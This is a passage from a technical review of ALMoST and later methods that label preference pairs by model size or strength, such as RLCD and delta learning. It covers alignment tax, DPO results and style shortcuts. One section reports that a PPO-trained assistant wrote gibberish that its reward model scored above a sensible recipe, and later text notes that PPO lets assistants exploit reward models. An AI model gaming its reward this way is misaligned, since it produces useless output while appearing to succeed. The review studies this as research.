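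Kim and colleagues acknowledge the loss as a limitation and attribute it to the model's size. They cite Bai and colleagues, who found that small models suffered "severe 'alignment taxes'" from reinforcement learning, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on most tests afterwards. Bai and colleagues also warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

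Size can't be the whole explanation, because Alpaca has the same base model and its MMLU score rose by nine points. Some of that gain may come from better test-taking rather than better knowledge. *MAPES* attributes part of an unusually large gain on a mathematics test to the trained model following the required answer format more closely. But even if better test-taking accounted for all of Alpaca's gain, the result would still show that a 7B model can go through assistant training without its MMLU score falling. On LAMBADA, however, Alpaca's score fell more than ALMoST's.

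Newer results on models of about this size also suggest that the training data affects how much a model loses on general tests. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all of the human helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF. Its MMLU score fell from 68.8% to 66.2%, almost the same drop as ALMoST's, and its average over five general tests fell from 76.9% to 71.5%. With a random selection of the data, the average fell by only 2.1 points, and the model kept most of the improvement in alignment. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found almost no loss on MMLU when it trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT, an openly available model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The score was 60.6% before training and between 60.6% and 61.9% afterwards, depending on which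 of eight datasets it used.

ALMoST's results date from 2023, and newer models have long since surpassed all the assistants in Kim and colleagues' tests. OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which is the same size as ALMoST, scores about twice as high on MMLU, although its prompt included five worked examples. Some developers now train on comparisons specifically to make models more capable, as *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, so the method does not have to cause a loss like ALMoST's. Kim and colleagues trained only a 7B assistant, so it is unknown whether a larger one would have avoided the loss.

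## Later tests and uses of ranking by model strength

ALMoST was one of several 2023 methods that decided which answer would count as better before any model wrote one. Most open projects later switched to using models to judge answers. In 2025 the idea returned in a simpler form that always prefers the answer from the larger of two models. One large study found that this works as well as a strong judge model, and another found that it barely works.

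### Other labels fixed in advance

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives one base model two prompts. For example, one prompt asks for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one, and the harmless reply becomes the chosen answer. RLCD kept the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible so that the replies would differ in little besides harmfulness. ALMoST did not match its prompts this way, since its Faithful prompt asks for a different format as well as better content.

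Like ALMoST, RLCD trains a reward model and then runs PPO. On 2,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness, its reward model, trained on replies from LLaMA-7B, agreed with people 64.4% of the time. A reward model trained on LLaMA-7B's judgments of reply pairs agreed 60.6% of the time. With LLaMA-30B, the two approaches were nearly equal, at 66.7% and 66.2%.

Yang and colleagues also had the judge relabel RLCD's own pairs. On helpfulness questions, GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained on the original labels to the one trained on the new labels 86.3% of the time when LLaMA-7B did the relabeling, but only 47.3% when LLaMA-30B did. Apparently, a small base model was much better at writing a good and a bad answer on request than at telling them apart, while a larger one could do both.

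*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that RLCD's labels can be wrong for individual pairs, and adds a step in which the model scores its own replies.

*Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) builds preference pairs by ranking whole models, as ALMoST does, but it uses models that were already aligned, with GPT-4 ranked above ChatGPT and ChatGPT above InstructGPT. DPO on these pairs improved a LLaMA-7B assistant even after supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping. Pairs of GPT-4 and InstructGPT responses, which had the widest gap in the ranking, worked best.

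Xu and colleagues also tried ALMoST's method, training a reward model on the pairs and running PPO against it. The resulting assistant lost every comparison. When asked to make a fried rice recipe vegan, it wrote gibberish that received a reward of 34.6, while a sensible recipe received 22.2. They suspected that the reward model had learned superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT.

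This result raises doubts about ALMoST's method but is not a clean test of it. The PPO runs that used OpenAssistant's reward models also made the assistant worse, so the training set-up may be part of the cause. RLCD and ALMoST both used PPO without such a collapse. RLCD's matched prompts may have left its reward model fewer superficial differences to learn.

### Model size as the only label

Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained with judge-based feedback. Several strong models answered 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scored the answers, and the scores determined which answer in each pair was labeled as preferred. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

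Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, kept the prompts and replaced everything else. A small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. They used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and averaged its scores on 11 tests:

| Preference data | Average score of the chosen model itself | Average score after DPO |
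|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The best pair matched the judged data, even though its chosen answers came from a model no better overall than the one being trained. One of the 11 tests, AlpacaEval 2, uses a model as judge and so might reward style. The result holds without it, as training on either dataset raises the average over the other ten from 61.7 to 66.1.

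When GPT-4o relabelled the best dataset, its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, so replacing the fifth of labels that differed brought no overall gain. This is encouraging for ALMoST's ranking rule, but the generators here were finished assistants, while ALMoST's were prompted base models, which fail in cruder ways, such as stopping after a few words.

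However, ranking answers correctly was not always enough to improve a model. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training the 8B model on answers from the 72B model paired with answers from the 32B or 14B model made it worse. DPO had lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs. The researchers think this did harm because even the rejected answers were much better than the 8B model's own.

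### Why two weak sources can teach a stronger model

Imitation pulls a model towards the answers it is trained on, so it harms a model that already writes better ones. DPO instead raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Features shared by both answers largely cancel out, and the model learns from the differences.

Geng and colleagues showed this by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81.1. The model had learned that more headings are better, and the data contained no upper limit. DPO with the labels reversed brought the average down to 1.1.

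They also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each classifier is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its error rate is arccos(α)/π, where α is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one. Take a student with α₀ = 0.6, which is right about 70% of the time, and two teachers with α = 0.3 and α = 0.1, which are right about 60% and 53% of the time. Copying either teacher would make the student worse. But training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the other's moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions, which has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the correct direction.

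The student improves, given a suitable amount of training, if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀s > 0

Here α_c and α_r belong to the better and worse teacher, and s measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. In the example, the first term is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, so s must be below about 0.21. Unrelated errors rarely overlap much in a high-dimensional space, so most pairs of teachers meet the condition. Training too long can still teach the student the teachers' errors.

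A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, so the proof supports the idea only by analogy. The experiment with headings also implies that if the larger model uses more headings, DPO can learn that habit just as readily as better reasoning.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the idea on mathematical reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer s1-7B's answers to s1-3B's, without checking any of the answers. It did about as well as when they trained it to prefer correct to incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Using stronger models for the preferred answers hardly changed the results in mathematics but improved them in science and programming.

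In another experiment, they took pairs of solutions from a single 4B model and trained on all four combinations of right and wrong final answers. Every combination raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when wrong answers were preferred to right ones. Some of the benefit of DPO may therefore have little to do with preferring the better answer. Which answer was preferred still mattered in one of Geng and colleagues' controls, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 63.9 to 64.3 after learning to prefer its own answers to a 3B model's, and fell to 63.2 with the labels reversed.

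Lee and colleagues also found that 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality, as scored by a judge model, worked about as well as all 16,500. ALMoST similarly filters its pairs, but by length and predicted votes instead of reasoning quality.

### Use in released models

Developers adopted the method quickly, especially for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning. For the reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The preference data for the other mode came from Tülu 3. Hugging Face trained the model on both sets with a variant of DPO and did not report the separate effect of the size-based pairs.

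In *Olmo 3*, the same two generators, both in reasoning mode, answered 200,000 prompts for the "Think" models. The developers had found that training their model further to imitate Qwen3-32B made it worse, but that Qwen3-32B's answers became useful again when paired with much weaker ones. They filtered only the chosen answers because they thought a mistake in a rejected answer might increase its contrast with the chosen one. They cite Geng and colleagues, SmolLM3 and a 2023 work by Kim and others, probably the ALMoST paper, for pairing models of different ability.

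The DPO stage raised 11 of the 7B Think model's 17 scores. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 67.8 to 75.1, and its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 57.6 to 62.7. Its scores on two tests of following precise instructions fell by about two points each.

The Olmo team left out a judge because judge-based data works best with a varied pool of models, and few open reasoning models existed. They had a larger pool for the "Instruct" version, which answers without long reasoning, and found that adding judged pairs to the size-based ones improved results further. More recently, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, used delta learning in the DPO stage of a 16-billion-parameter open model.

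### When style gives the label away

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that using a single pair of generators creates a flaw that more data can't fix. Each model's writing has patterns, such as using bullet points or putting answers in bold. If one model always writes the chosen answer, its patterns predict the label whether or not they make an answer better.

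Suppose that the chosen model uses bullet points in a share p_c of its answers and the rejected model in a share p_r. A classifier that sees only whether an answer has bullet points can then identify the chosen one with accuracy

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

If 70% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected answers have bullet points, only the chosen answer has them in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has them in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. The other 38% of pairs are ties, where the classifier guesses and gets half right. Its accuracy is therefore 56% + 19% = 75%.

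An overall average can also hide the problem. If one model uses more bullet points in mathematics and the other uses more in programming, the two may use them equally often overall, but a model in training can still learn a different shortcut for each subject.

The researchers found large differences of this kind. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while in a judged dataset drawn from many models, the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of similar length but formatted them differently. Given a random answer from each, a classifier that used only formatting ranked them correctly about 83% of the time, and almost always did so for another pair of models.

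To measure the effect on training, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of the judged dataset and replaced its answers with answers from one pair of models at a time. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the dataset was designed for, by 4.80 points on four tests. Training on answers from each of five single pairs changed that average by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with a mean change of −0.14.

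They also built a dataset from nine generators, ranked by their benchmark scores, with no judge. The table gives the average gain over seven tests, in percentage points:

| Model trained | Many generators with a judge | Single pairs, average | Nine generators without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 3.18 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | 3.83 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 2.64 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
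| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Adding generators helped three of the four models, but all four still did much worse than with the judged data. The evidence that style is the cause is indirect, because the researchers did not remove the style differences and retrain. The nine-generator dataset also differed in which models wrote the answers and how they were ranked, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

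### Why the two studies disagree

The closest comparison is between two studies that trained OLMo 2 models. Geng and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B answers over 1.5B answers and reached an average score of 55.0, compared with 54.8 using the original judged data. Curci and colleagues trained the 1B version and found no useful effect from single pairs. At least three differences between the studies could explain the different results.

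The first possible explanation is the choice of generators. Geng and colleagues got gains of 2.1 to 6.2 points from three pairs of models, and Curci and colleagues didn't try the best of these, a Qwen 2.5 pair. Some of the pairs Curci and colleagues did use, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, may also have been too strong for a 1B model, much like the 72B model's answers that harmed the 8B model. But this can't explain the poor results with Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected model.

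Model size is another possible explanation. Curci and colleagues trained some 7B and 8B models, and single pairs gave poor results with these too. But even the judged data improved these models by less than two points, so any difference would have been hard to detect. Most of these models were also finished chat models, while Geng and colleagues started from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

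The learning rate may also matter. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data often caused severe damage at learning rates that suited the judged data, so they searched lower rates for it. They read this sensitivity as another sign of a shortcut. A low rate limits the damage but also how much the model can learn, which would fit gains close to zero.

Running each study's generators with the other's model and settings would help separate these explanations. Until then, the safest reading is that size-based labels can match a judge with some pairs of generators but may not with others.

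### Style and label in ALMoST's comparisons

ALMoST is less exposed to this problem than a single pair of generators would be. Its three middle generators supply both chosen and rejected answers, so their habits can't consistently mark an answer as good. The top generator's habits still can, because its answer is chosen in all four of its possible pairings and it is the only generator with the Faithful prompt.

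For example, suppose 70% of answers written with the Faithful prompt contain a numbered list, compared with 20% of answers from each of the other generators. A classifier that looks only for lists would be right 75% of the time in the four pairings that include the top generator and 50% of the time in the other six. If all ten pairings were equally common, its overall accuracy would be 60%. The real share of pairs that include the top generator is probably higher than 40%, because its longer answers pass the length filter more easily.

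The entanglement of quality and style affects the ranking rule as well as the reward model. Pairs drawn from the three lowest-ranked generators probably had small gaps in quality, and Geng and colleagues' results suggest that models learn little from such pairs. Much of the useful signal may then come from pairs that include the top generator, where quality and style are hardest to separate.

Two results suggest that the reward model learned more than this style. It beat the length rule on Helpful-base and improved the self-play data, and in both cases the competing replies came mostly from a single model. It may still have learned to prefer lists and headings, because answers from one model also vary in format.

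Applying the newer findings to ALMoST also requires an inference, because Geng and colleagues and Curci and colleagues both used DPO, while ALMoST uses a separate reward model and PPO. The reward model might pick up style to a different degree, and PPO lets the assistant write new answers that exploit the reward model, as happened in Xu and colleagues' work. A more direct test would give all the generators the Faithful prompt and the same number of demonstrations, so that they differed only in size. The labels would still carry some information about quality, since the three model sizes kept their expected order under that prompt in Kim and colleagues' test.
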